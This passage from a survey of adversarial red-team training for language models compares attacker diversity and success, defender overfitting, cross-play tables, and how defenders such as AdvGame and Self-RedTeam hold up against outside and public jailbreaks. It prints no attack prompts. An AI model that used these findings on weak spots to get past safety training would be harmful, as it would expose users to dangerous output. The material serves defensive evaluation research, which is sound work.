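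Counting different words is a poor test of whether an attacker has collapsed into a narrow set of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers against GPT-4.1, two of them with methods meant to keep their wording varied. The first method made the prompts somewhat more diverse but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the second changed little. The researchers read samples of the prompts and found that all three attackers relied on a narrow set of pretexts. The target model was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adapting defender would have forced more variety.

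Wen and colleagues add that varied attacks aren't necessarily effective, so they measure each attacker's success against defenders from different stages of training. A developer needs to test both the variety and the success of attacks, since an attacker can repeat one successful trick or produce hundreds of different prompts that all fail.

### Testing for overfitting to the training partner

A defender can also become very good against its own attacker and stay weak against others. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, the defender's rate of harmless replies to its attacker levelled off near 100%, far above what their models achieved on WildJailbreak. Training against a fixed set of attacks also produced near-perfect training scores, but weaker results than Self-RedTeam on most outside tests.

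Cross-play, which La Malfa and colleagues used in their experiment, is one way to check whether a defender has overfitted to the attacker it trained against. It works best as a full table, with every defender tested against every attacker. An overfitted defender does well against its own attacker and worse against attackers of similar strength from other training runs. Without the full table, a good defender can look weak because the attacker it faced was strong.

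The attackers also need to be of different kinds. AdvGame penalises its attacker for moving away from the starting model, which keeps its attacks close to ordinary language. AdvGame's Qwen defender let through 11.3% of the requests when this attacker had ten tries at each, but 25.3% when Paulus and colleagues used an automated method that has full access to the model and produces unreadable text. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against that method, letting through 23.4%, but was much weaker against readable attacks.

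Older public jailbreaks can expose the same weakness. AdvGame cut the attack success rate for its Llama model from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on a collection of jailbreaks shared online. WildJailbreak was not a fully independent test, because the training used undisguised requests from the same dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender also did much worse on the shared jailbreaks, letting through 24.0% of them but only 4.7% of HarmBench's requests. They suspect this was because the attacker used a narrow range of tactics, and suggest adding jailbreaks from other sources to the training.
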